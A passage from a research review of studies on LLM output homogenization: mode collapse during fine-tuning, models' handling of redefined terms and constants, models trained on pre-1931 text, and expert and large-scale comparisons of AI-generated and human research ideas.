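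The theory and the experiments both support this mechanism. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that, with enough SFT examples, a model's diversity approaches that of the data. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, likewise attributes the loss at SFT to fine-tuning data that are less varied than the pretraining text, and adds that the problem is worse in larger models. When variety falls sharply at SFT, the examples are therefore the first thing to check.

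In Olmo 3, other models wrote many of those examples. OpenAI had tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human preferences before their answers ended up in Instruct's SFT data. Some of Instruct's narrowing could therefore come from human raters, even though its own DPO stage used none. The 62% that Think lost at SFT is also consistent with its two teachers having narrowed during their own training, whatever the cause.

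Preference-tuned teachers can't be the whole explanation, though, because Olmo 3 regained variety when developers trained it on data from the GPT models. The number of teachers also seems to matter. If one teacher's answers nearly always compare time to a river and another's nearly always compare it to a thief, an equal mix of the two is more varied than either alone. Karouzos and colleagues therefore recommend drawing SFT examples from several models with different training. But adding teachers won't help if they all tend to give the same answer, and Jiang and colleagues found that models from different developers often give similar ones.

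The same difficulty affects claims about base models. People have posted a great deal of chatbot output online since late 2022. A base model trained on recent web pages could therefore learn how assistants talk before any assistant training, including stock phrases like "Sure! Happy to help" and the metaphors they use most. Fortier and colleagues mention this as a possible reason Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other two models to converge. They did not examine its pretraining data, so this remains a guess.

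Hamilton and Mimno's word counts are slight evidence that OLMo 3's pretraining data includes stories written by chatbots. "Elara", one of the most common names in the models' stories, is practically absent from a collection of 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, but appears 1.2 times per million words in the fiction from the pretraining data. Chatbot-written stories could explain the difference, but so could a fashion among amateur fantasy writers. Either way, the name is far too rare in the pretraining data to explain how often the models use it.

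The river metaphor is harder to trace because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Repeating Fortier and colleagues' prompts on a base model trained only on text from before 2022 would help. If the model still chose the river after a friendly opening, chatbot transcripts could not be the reason. Researchers could also run SFT with only human-written examples. The LIMA experiment came close, but Claude wrote its 30 metaphors, so the model may have learned an assistant's literary style along with the format.

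There is fairly good evidence so far that pretraining supplies many of the answers models favour. In Olmo 3, variety falls most clearly during SFT. Preference tuning narrows some models considerably after SFT. It is unknown how much preference tuning also contributes through the training data that tuned models write for other models, but it could account for a large share of the convergence.

### From metaphors and summaries to definitions

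Scientific concepts fall somewhere between summaries and metaphors in how much their subject determines them. An article largely determines what a good summary of it contains, so 16 similar summaries may all be good ones. Almost nothing determines the choice of a metaphor, and no argument could show that time is a river rather than a thief. Physicists have some freedom in choosing a definition of simultaneity, but they can give reasons for their choice.

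Karouzos and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures can't identify which viewpoints a model has lost. A 62% fall in average distance doesn't show whether a model still expresses the convention view of simultaneity. Finding out would require listing the framings in a field's literature and counting how often each copy of the model uses them, which none of these studies did.

The metaphor experiments are most informative about defaults. If definitions behave like metaphors, a few SFT examples that use the textbook definition would strengthen it considerably, while a single example of a minority definition would have little effect. Developers who want assistants to mention a minority definition would then need to include it several times in the SFT data. This may be too pessimistic about minority definitions, because the sandwich was implausible by design, whereas Poincaré's view was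 unusual but well argued.

A model that still calls time a river after one SFT example comparing time to a sandwich has only kept its default, since nobody asked it to reason about time as a sandwich. Three less common metaphors in the base model's prompt had a much stronger effect than that one SFT example, so a user's definition in the prompt might also outweigh a strong default.

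## What models do when a familiar term is given a new meaning

A definition in the prompt can override a model's default meaning for a term only if the model can apply the new definition, which takes several abilities. Suppose a user defines "planet" as any body massive enough for its own gravity to make it round, but too light to be a star. Some planetary scientists favour a definition like this. The official 2006 definition excludes moons and dwarf planets such as Pluto.

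If a user redefines "planet" to include all round worlds, a model must at least follow that meaning and answer yes when asked whether the Moon is a planet. Keeping to the meaning over a long argument is harder. Ten pages into an essay, the model shouldn't mention "the eight planets" or explain that Titan isn't a planet because it orbits Saturn. To judge the redefinition, the model has to work out what it is useful for. A geologist gains one word for all the round worlds, which often have similar layered interiors, while someone who studies orbits loses a convenient way to separate planets from moons. A model might also propose the redefinition unasked, for example when a user only wants to know why Pluto has mountains and glaciers.

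A model that proposed this definition today could be repeating a minority view from its training text rather than inventing the definition. Most experiments test only whether models follow a meaning they are given, and models did poorly in the early ones.

### The Redefine task

In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One of the 11 winners was Xudong Shen's Redefine. A typical item redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the choices. The hypothesis was that larger models are more confident in the usual meanings of symbols and words, which makes those meanings harder to override.

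*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest and its results. Redefine has 1,244 items. When contractors answered a random sample of at least 50, they agreed with the intended answer every time. A program compared the probabilities each model gave to the two options, so the models didn't have to write anything. A model that gave "4" a probability of 2% and "3" a probability of 6% would be wrong on that item. Random guessing would be right half the time.

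In every series of models, the largest did worse than the smallest. All the series started above chance, but at their largest size, over half had fallen to chance or below, including Chinchilla and PaLM, the two largest models in the test.

Most of these were base models, so preference tuning can't be the main cause. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the prompt conflicts with the text a model saw in pretraining, and that larger models rely more on the pretraining text. Tuning models to follow instructions didn't reliably help. In a related task, where models had to repeat a sentence without correcting its spelling mistakes, performance fell more steeply with size in two tuned series than in the others.

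The small models may have scored better by repeating the prompt rather than by understanding the redefinition. The prompt contains "462", so a model that tends to repeat what it has just read could favor 4 without connecting the number to π. A larger model that had learned a lot about π would favor 3. If so, knowledge of π grew faster with model size than the ability to override it, and no ability was lost.

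The trend also didn't appear everywhere. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) tested eight Pythia models on Redefine at eight points during pretraining. These are open base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Neither model size nor the amount of training text had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Accuracy did seem to fall during training in the two largest models, so the decline may begin only at a certain size.

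Models behave similarly with code. In Python, `len` returns the length of something and `print` displays it. If a program's first line swaps the two names, correct code must then use `print` to get a length and `len` to display something. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) found that large models still preferred the usual continuation, which was now wrong. Programmers rarely swap these names, so next-token pretraining gives a model little practice at tracking the change.

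### What reasoning changes

The models in the contest had to choose an answer immediately. Reasoning models can first write out that π now means 462 and then read off the digit. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reran nine of the contest's tasks on Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3, varying how long each model reasoned. On Redefine, Claude Sonnet 4 became more accurate with longer reasoning, while the accuracy of o3 and o4-mini stayed about the same.

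So longer reasoning did not make these models revert to the usual meaning. The experiment varied the length of reasoning but not the size of the model, so it doesn't show whether larger models from 2025 still did worse than smaller ones. In Parikh's census, by contrast, most models gave more conventional answers with reasoning switched on. The two findings are compatible, because reasoning may lead a model to the standard example when the prompt leaves the choice open, but gives it a chance to apply a definition when the prompt states one.

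Reasoning did not always help. In another contest task, the model has to give a famous quotation with a different last word, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". The two OpenAI models did better on it with longer reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped when it began to reason and then stayed level.

Gema and colleagues also found that a familiar framing could mislead a reasoning model. They gave o3 a trivial counting question, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, in the style of a famous paradox. o3 did better when they added more irrelevant puzzles to the prompt. They attribute this to o3 associating famous problems with difficulty, and to the extra puzzles making the famous problem harder to recognise. If they are right, o3 was sometimes responding to the famous problem instead of the one in the prompt. A model could make the same mistake when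 someone gives an old term a new meaning, because the question will still look like the old one.

### Redefined constants and units

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) used more varied redefinitions and harder questions about them. It covered common units of measure and 15 mathematical and physical constants, and gave each constant several new values, from plausible to absurd. For example, π became 4.5, then 500, then −10. Other versions swapped constants, giving π the value of the golden ratio or of Planck's constant, so a model had to suppress one memorised number and recall another.

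Some questions needed a single step, such as multiplying π by 3. If π is redefined as 4.5, the answer is 13.5, but a model that reverts to the usual value outputs 9.42. Most of the hardest questions didn't name the constant, so the model had to infer that it was relevant.

Stringli and colleagues tested several model families and found that larger models reverted to the memorised values more often. Changing the prompt affected how often this happened but didn't eliminate it. Larger models were also more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline. These results suggest the problem in the Redefine task persisted in newer models, at least on some kinds of redefinition.

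However, some of the harder questions are a doubtful test of reasoning. One asks for the surface area of the Earth. For a radius of 6,371 kilometres, the formula $4\pi r^2$ gives about 510 million square kilometres with the usual π and about 731 million with π redefined as 4.5. But redefining a symbol doesn't change the size of the Earth. If "π" now means 4.5, the area of a sphere is no longer $4\pi r^2$, and 510 million is still the right answer. A model that gives this answer could be reverting to memory, or it could have understood the redefinition better than the question's designers did.

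Units don't have this problem, because people can choose them. Stringli and colleagues redefined a minute as 100 seconds. An egg that needs 300 seconds to boil then needs 3 minutes instead of 5, but it spends just as long in the water. To reason well from a new definition, a model has to identify which statements change with the definition and which don't. Redefining "planet" to include the Moon, for example, changes the number of planets but not the Moon's orbit.

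The contractors' perfect agreement on Redefine therefore doesn't tell us how people would do on these harder questions. Many would probably object that π can't be 500. Neither study gives credit for such an objection, since the intended answer always accepts the redefinition. Both therefore test the ability to follow a new meaning rather than to judge it. A good judge would find a 100-second minute workable but inconvenient, a π of 500 useless for geometry, and the round-body definition of a planet worth arguing about.

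### How one sentence can undo a definition

A model that follows a definition at first may not keep to it. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) tested the effect of putting another sentence between the definition and the question. The study used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a medium-sized open model, and 30 common words, which form 870 ordered pairs.

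In the running example, the researchers told the model to interpret "letter" as if it were "mouse" and then gave it the unfinished sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over all the word pairs, the instruction raised the probability that the next word would be the redefined one ("letter") from 0% to 59%, and lowered the probability of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. The model therefore used the new meaning when nothing else interfered.

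The researchers then inserted a sentence after the instruction, without explaining its purpose. When the sentence was "The letter eats crumbs", which fits the new meaning, almost nothing changed. When it was "The mouse eats crumbs", an ordinary English sentence, the model went back to preferring "mouse". In a smaller check with 56 pairs, the instruction explicitly applied to the rest of the conversation, but the ordinary sentence still raised the probability of "mouse" by 34 percentage points and lowered that of "letter" by 28.

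Some sentences could even reverse the instruction's effect. When the prompt said that "mouse" meant "letter" and the next sentence was "The letter eats crumbs", the model behaved much as if it had been told the opposite. The same sentences had little effect when the prompt contained no redefinition.

Going back to "mouse" isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who says to read "letter" as "mouse" has explained how to interpret "letter" but hasn't banned the word "mouse". Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that their instruction concerns interpretation while their test measures which word the model produces. They also tested only one model and gave it no chance to reason, though reasoning might well have helped.

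Despite those limits, this experiment comes closest of these to testing whether a model keeps to a meaning over a long argument. An essay that redefines "planet" will almost certainly contain ordinary uses of the word, such as a quoted statement that Pluto isn't one. If one such sentence can weaken the definition, an essay full of them might do so repeatedly. Goworek and Dubossarsky inserted only one sentence at a time, so they don't show how the effect would build up. But they cite a 2026 study by Camassa and Shiller in which repeated contrary examples led models to abandon an explicit instruction. Standard capability tests did not reliably predict which models would do this.

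### Models trained only on old text

It is hard to test whether current models can judge or propose a redefinition, because their training data includes the outcomes of past disputes. Output that praises Einstein's definition of simultaneity may just be repeating a textbook. Wolf's proposed test avoids this by using discoveries too recent to be in the training data. Another approach is to train a model only on text from before a conceptual change and see whether it produces the change.

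Several such models now exist. The largest named here is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model developed by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford (Willison, 2026). They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*). They used examples from old reference works to teach it to answer questions, which kept the habits of modern chatbots out of its training. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913.

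The most relevant one for simultaneity is GPT-1905, with 3.3 billion parameters. According to its model card, *GPT-1905*, it was trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers published before 1905. It should therefore have learned Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity. However, all of its training text was in English, and Poincaré's essay on the measurement of time had appeared only in French, so the model was probably never trained on the essay's minority framing.

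The closest thing to an experiment on conceptual change uses a related model, GPT-1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that its developer trained by reinforcement learning on observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. These include radioactive decay, the light from hot objects (blackbody radiation), and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model has to explain why the physics it learned fails. This version scored 0.58 on the developer's physics evaluation, and a later version did better.

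Even a high score wouldn't show that the model can propose a redefinition without being asked. The prompt supplies the observation that conflicts with the old theory, and the training rewards the model for criticizing it. Explaining why a theory fails is also a smaller step than introducing a new concept, such as light that comes in packets. If the scoring relies on modern physics, the reward could steer the model toward the modern answer.

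Later knowledge may also have leaked into the training text. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the card for a stricter version, says that the standard GPT-1900 base model was trained on some text from after 1900. The version that the physics reasoning models build on had extra pretraining on physics texts from before 1905, according to its card, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. Those texts could contain the idea that the model is supposed to find, because Max Planck introduced packets of energy in 1900 to explain blackbody radiation.

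*A Language Model from 1913* compares how well each model predicts text from before and after its cutoff, measured in bits per byte, where lower means better prediction. TypewriterLM's base version scored 1.24 on earlier text and 1.60 on later text, and GPT-1900 scored 1.46 and 2.04. Gaps this large suggest that the models were trained on little later text. But a few leaked pages about relativity could ruin a test of whether a model can reinvent the theory, and they would hardly affect these averages.

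If one of these models failed to propose a new concept, the failure would be hard to interpret, because the models are weak enough to fail for reasons unrelated to a bias toward consensus framings. The chat version of talkie scored 22.6 on the historical knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Modern models are far more capable, but they already know the answers.

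No one has found a clear case of a historical model redefining a term unprompted. A larger model would make the test fairer, and talkie's developers said in April 2026 that they were training one at the level of GPT-3. If it has the same 1930 cutoff, its training text will cover relativity, so the test would need a later conceptual change. One candidate is Claude Shannon's 1948 definition of information, which depends on how improbable a message is and ignores what it means. Researchers could ask the model ordinary questions about telegraphs and telephones many times and count how often it separated the amount of information in a message from its meaning. They would also have to search the training text for precursors, because in 1928 Ralph Hartley had already proposed a measure of information that ignored meaning.

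## Expert ratings of single research ideas

Experts can judge a research idea more easily than they can test whether a model would redefine a concept unprompted. A model asked for a research idea has to supply something of its own, and experts can say whether they have seen it before. If a model's answers were always conventional, experts should rate its ideas as less novel than those of working researchers.

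### The 2024 comparison with researchers

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them (24 did both). The model was the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

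All the ideas were about prompting (how to word and order requests to a language model) because such projects are cheap to carry out. They covered seven topics, such as reducing factual errors and measuring a model's uncertainty. Whenever a researcher picked a topic, the team generated an AI idea on the same topic, because reviewers could otherwise have preferred one side just for its more exciting topics. All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model then rewrote them in one style. In a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones. The AI proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the human ones.

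To produce the AI ideas, a program retrieved relevant papers and had Claude write 4,000 short ideas on each topic. It removed near-duplicates, expanded the rest into full proposals and ranked them by having Claude compare them in pairs. Reviewers received 49 of the top-ranked proposals. They also received 49 that one of the researchers had picked by hand from the same pool, 17 of which were in both sets. The 298 reviews gave these average scores on a scale from 1 to 10:

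| Score | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by Claude | AI ideas, picked by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The ideas Claude selected scored 0.8 points higher for novelty than the human ideas, a little under half the standard deviation of the reviews. Both sets of AI ideas scored significantly higher for novelty whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. No other score differed significantly in all three tests for both sets. AI ideas seemed slightly less feasible, but that difference could be due to chance.

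The comparison put the human writers at a disadvantage because it matched their ordinary ideas against the best-ranked ideas from a large AI-generated pool. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea in about the top 43% of those they had worked on.

Reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and checked whether the groups agreed on which ideas were among the best and which among the worst. Agreement was 56.1%, compared with 50% by chance and 71.9% for papers submitted to a major machine learning conference. A single idea's score is therefore unreliable. But random disagreement would tend to hide the novelty gap, so it is a poor explanation for it.

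### What counted as novel

The review form asked whether an idea was creative, different from existing work on the topic, and insightful. A 5 meant the idea differed from existing ones, but not enough for a new paper. A 6 meant the differences were probably enough, and an 8 required major differences from all existing ideas. The average AI idea was close to the threshold for a publishable paper and well below an 8. A few AI ideas scored much higher, and the highest novelty score in any single review was 10 for an AI idea and 8 for a human one.

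An idea can earn a good score on this form by combining familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. In one of Claude's short ideas, "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting", a model is prompted to imagine being several experts at once. Each expert answers the question and states a confidence, and the spread of these numbers measures the uncertainty. The physics vocabulary is unusual here, but "uncertainty" and "confidence" keep their ordinary meanings in the field. A heterodox redefinition would be, for example, the claim that a confidence score makes no sense for a question with several good answers, and that "uncertainty" should mean something else there.

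The study was badly suited to detecting a proposal of that kind from anyone. Its template asked for a problem, a method, an experiment and a worked example in which the method succeeds where existing ones fail. The form defined effectiveness as beating existing methods, but a new definition of uncertainty might change what methods ought to measure, leaving no existing method to compare against. Si and colleagues also excluded position and analysis papers, where arguments about definitions are most likely to appear, because judgments of such papers tend to be very subjective.

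Reviewers' comments suggest that the human writers were often cautious. Many human ideas applied a known technique to a new problem or slightly changed an existing method, and reviewers expected some of them to work without being groundbreaking. Reviewers often called the AI ideas new, but also complained about vague details, unsuitable datasets and unrealistic assumptions. So the novelty gap may partly reflect a difference in caution. A researcher who has run failed experiments has reasons to avoid strange ideas, and Claude, which was asked for something novel, did not have to weigh those reasons as heavily.

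A high novelty score can also mean that the reviewer didn't find the earlier work. The form encouraged reviewers to search, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to show that an idea wasn't new, but reviewers spent only about half an hour on each review. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look specifically for overlap between 50 AI-written research documents and published work. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed significantly from one. This suggests that some ideas that look new to a reviewer have already been published. It doesn't show that AI ideas are less original than human ones, since human proposals also overlap with earlier work.

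### Scores after researchers carried out the ideas

A promising proposal may disappoint when someone tries it. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one idea from the first study. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and the model had written 24. The researchers chose topics, and the team then assigned them ideas at random. Each researcher spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change experimental details such as datasets, but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

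| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for AI ideas fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points on all four measures, while scores for human ideas fell only on the overall measure, by 0.6 points. The AI ideas' larger drop was statistically significant on every measure. AI ideas finished with lower scores than human ideas on all four, but with 43 projects, those final gaps could be due to chance.

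The first reviewers had often assumed that a method would work and rated the idea on that assumption, while the second group could see whether it did. One reviewer noted that an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" was hardly better than asking the model to be empathetic. The second group also noticed missing comparisons with established methods, measurements that didn't match those in other papers, heavy computing requirements and results that might not generalise. The first group, who had only the proposals to read, had missed nearly all of these problems.

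The researchers who carried out the projects are partly responsible for weak experiments, since they could have added comparisons. But reviewers gave the AI and human projects nearly the same marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, so poor execution is unlikely to explain why the AI ideas' scores fell further. In six AI projects, participants used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human judges, which made the work less impressive. Excluding those six projects did not change the conclusions.

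The one-point fall in novelty is odd, because carrying out an idea doesn't change how much it differs from earlier work. Poor results may have lowered reviewers' opinion of everything else. The overall score in the second round was closely correlated with all the others, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, a method may sound more novel in a proposal than it looks in code. In the code, for example, "quantum superposition" is a prompt asking for several answers with confidence scores. The study can't separate these explanations.

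In the follow-up, the AI ideas lost their advantage in novelty but were not rated clearly less novel than the human ideas. At least for prompting research, experts did not find the model's selected ideas more conventional than their colleagues' ideas at either stage.

### Ratings of newer models

Experts rate later models above those of 2024. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer scientists compare pairs of AI proposals more than 6,000 times without knowing which system wrote which. For each task, every system started from the same titles and abstracts, those of the papers that a real paper had cited. The team converted the votes into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. For novelty, GPT-5.1 had the highest rating, at 1,209, and GPT-4o, the 2024 model, was at 881. On the standard Elo scale, that gap means GPT-5.1 would be expected to win about 87% of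 comparisons between the two, counting a tie as half a win.

These ratings compare models only with each other, so they don't show whether any model is more novel than a person. They also don't isolate novelty very well. Across systems, novelty ratings correlated above 0.95 with ratings for feasibility, significance, specificity and overall quality. Low-rated systems often wrote short or generic proposals, while top-rated systems included formulas, algorithms and experimental plans. Chen and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign of general reasoning ability. Experts may also have rated more detailed proposals higher on everything, including novelty.

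The workflow around a model also affected its ratings. DeepSeek V3.2 had a novelty rating of 1,082 by itself and 1,203 inside AI-Researcher, a system that has the model reflect on its proposals and revise them. Most of the other workflows lowered its rating. A single conventional proposal therefore doesn't show the limit of what the same weights can produce.

Most of the models in that comparison date from 2025. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) included four models released in 2026 and two older ones, though several were small or fast versions. As part of a larger comparison with published research, 11 reviewers read 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was 9 points for contribution and 20 for expected success. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with only 16 proposals,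 scored higher than the papers on contribution (64 compared with 54) but lower on expected success.

This was a harder test than the one in 2024, because researchers had already carried out the ideas in the papers, whereas nobody had tried the AI proposals. It was also less blind. Reviewers thought a model had written the document in 86% of their reviews of AI proposals and 39% of their reviews of papers, so some may have marked proposals down for seeming artificial. The results support the earlier finding that AI ideas are weakest on whether they will work. But the review form had no separate score for novelty, so the results can't show whether 2026 models' ideas are more or less novel than researchers'.

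### Novelty of one idea and variety of a set

A reviewer who rates an idea for novelty compares it with published work. Variety depends on how a set of ideas compare with one another. Suppose a model writes ten proposals. Nine are versions of one unusual idea that reviewers would each give a 7, and the tenth gets a 5. Ten researchers meanwhile write ten proposals, each a small change to a different existing method, and each gets a 5:

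| | Average novelty | Distinct ideas | Chance that two random proposals share an idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.8 | 2 | 80% |
| Researchers | 5.0 | 10 | 0% |

The model scores higher on novelty, but its ideas are much less varied. Its advantage would also disappear once the first of the nine versions was published, because the other eight would then have a very similar predecessor, which earns a 3 on the 2024 form. The model's average would drop to 3.6.

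Reviewers in the 2024 study had little chance to notice this kind of repetition. Each wrote fewer than four reviews on average, with human and AI ideas mixed together, and the program had already removed near-duplicates. The program counted a new idea as a duplicate if its embedding had a similarity above 0.8 to that of any earlier idea on the same topic. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on a topic, or 5%, remained. The number of distinct ideas almost stopped growing as the program generated more, even though Claude's prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction to avoid repeating them.

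The true number of distinct ideas may be lower still. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" closely resembled "Quantum Superposition Prompting", which also gathers several possible answers and derives uncertainty from them. Their similarity was 0.77, below the 0.8 cutoff, so the program would have kept both. But the shared topic and template may have pushed some distinct ideas above the cutoff.

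This repetition is what one would expect from mode collapse, but it doesn't prove it, because the study had no base model for comparison. Nor did it compare the model with a person asked for 4,000 ideas on one topic, and most people would presumably start repeating themselves long before the end. Even a varied source produces more duplicates as the number of draws grows.

The same experiment is good evidence against the claim that every answer from a language model is conventional, since experts rated the selected ideas as more novel than their colleagues' ideas. It is weaker evidence about a typical answer, because the rated proposals were the top-ranked ones left after duplicates were removed. A user who asks once and takes the first idea gets no such selection. The repetition does support the claim that a model's answers resemble one another, so a thousand users asking about the same topic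 might receive far fewer than a thousand distinct ideas.

Training a model to improve each idea separately could make its set of ideas narrower. Si and colleagues suggested training models to produce better ideas by using experimental results as a reward, and *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) tested this with a program that carried out a model's ideas automatically. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) reports that in a system trained this way, the average reward rose, but the best ideas did not improve and the model increasingly proposed simple ones. Ideas that took longer reasoning were less likely to run successfully, so the reward discouraged them. This kind of reward also scores each idea separately and gives no credit for variety among them.

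Experiments in which people brainstorm with a model instead measure how similar the users' own ideas become. Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that writers who could see AI story ideas produced slightly more similar stories. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) puts the increase at less than one point on a similarity score that was about 90 without AI ideas. Its modified version of the experiment, which used AI ideas from varied personas, found no significant increase, though it had a third as many observations. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), people who had seen a model's strategies kept producing more similar ideas after the help ended. But in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), mixing ChatGPT's ideas with those of earlier participants made people's ideas more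 diverse. All these results depend on what each person saw and how they used it. Writers who see the same suggestion may converge on it, even if the model could have given each of them a different one, or they may each react against it in their own way.

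## Large collections of AI ideas compared with human research

An expert who rates one idea at a time can't tell whether a model keeps proposing the same kind of idea. Finding out requires a large collection of AI ideas and a comparable collection of human ones. Three teams built such collections in 2026, and all found differences between models and people. None compared a model before and after a stage of training, so something other than training could explain the differences.

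### Variety within a research area

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, grouped papers from 12 fields by their shared references into 155 research areas, such as offshore wind power and pancreatic cancer treatment. From these areas they drew 11,520 sets of five related papers as starting points for new ideas. They gave five models the titles and abstracts and had them propose studies, either in a single step or within one of four agent frameworks. These frameworks are programs that have a model search for more papers, criticise its drafts or hold a discussion between assigned roles. The models produced 219,655 usable ideas.

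Tang and Yang compared the AI ideas with published papers by having the model Gemma 4 summarize each text's research question and methods, then embedding the summaries. They measured breadth as the average distance (1 minus the similarity) between texts from the same area. It was 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers, a difference of 7.5%. AI ideas were less varied in every field except mathematics. The gap is modest, perhaps because the models started from thousands of different sets of papers, which forced some variety. When Si and colleagues had one model write 4,000 ideas on a single topic, only about 5% remained after they removed near-duplicates.

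Tang and Yang also measured how far each idea lay from the average position of its five seed papers. The average distance was 0.322 for AI ideas and 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the seeds. The results depended heavily on the framework:

| Source of ideas | Breadth | Distance from seed papers |
|---|---|---|
| Single step, no search | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 |
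| AIScientist | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 |
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 |

Switching from a single step to Agent Laboratory raised the ideas' distance from their starting literature from 0.265 to 0.382. That closes about four fifths of the gap to human papers without changing the models' weights. How people use a model therefore has a large effect on how closely it follows that literature. However, Agent Laboratory's ideas were also the most similar to one another.

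The prompt that Tang and Yang used in all 12 fields may explain both results. It requires a plan that specifies which machine learning models and datasets to use. If every idea about forest governance has to include a machine learning experiment, the ideas will be less like the literature on forest governance and more like one another. Distance from the seed papers is therefore a poor measure of originality.

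Another test measured what share of the next year's most frequent keywords appeared in each collection. AI ideas covered 28.5% of them and follow-on human papers 36.5%. The single-step ideas covered 33.1% and Agent Laboratory's 25.0%, so moving further from the seed papers did not bring ideas closer to what researchers did next. But an idea that broke with a field's consensus would probably miss most of the field's popular keywords, so a low score isn't evidence of conventional thinking.

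In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models using material from 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the central puzzle, background facts and authors' hypotheses from each preprint. The researchers discarded any puzzle or background that contained a sentence too similar to the authors' hypotheses. They then gave the models only the remaining puzzles and backgrounds and had them propose hypotheses.

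The 19 models that answered without reasoning gave similar hypotheses for the same paper. Reasoning models differed more from one another and covered a wider range. Model size alone didn't explain this difference, and models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies. The comparison between reasoning models and people gave no robust result, so it is unclear whether these models cover as wide a range as people do.

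### Problems, gaps and methods

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, sorted ideas by category, which shows what kinds of ideas there are, while embeddings show only how spread out the ideas are. They took 11,683 papers from three machine learning conferences and from *Nature Communications*, which covers the natural sciences. For each paper, they extracted the main idea and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and had each model propose an idea.

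GPT-5.4-mini labelled every idea by the gap that motivated it and by its approach, with seven categories for each. One category of gap, bridging, covers ideas motivated by a need to connect separate bodies of work. A category of approach, synthesis, covers ideas that mainly combine or unify existing methods. The table also shows how evenly each source used the categories, on a scale from 0 (always the same one) to 1 (all seven equally often):

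| | Human papers | Range across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging as the motivation | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Synthesis as the approach | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
| Evenness across motivations | 0.926 | 0.550 to 0.758 |
| Evenness across approaches | 0.920 | 0.723 to 0.879 |

Chen and colleagues also had a model condense each idea into one sentence and looked at the main verb. The verb was "integrate" in 34.2% of ideas from two of the models, compared with 2.35% of human ideas. "Replace" was about ten times as common for human ideas as for the models' ideas. The human ideas more often changed a specific component or assumption, while the models tended to combine popular techniques.

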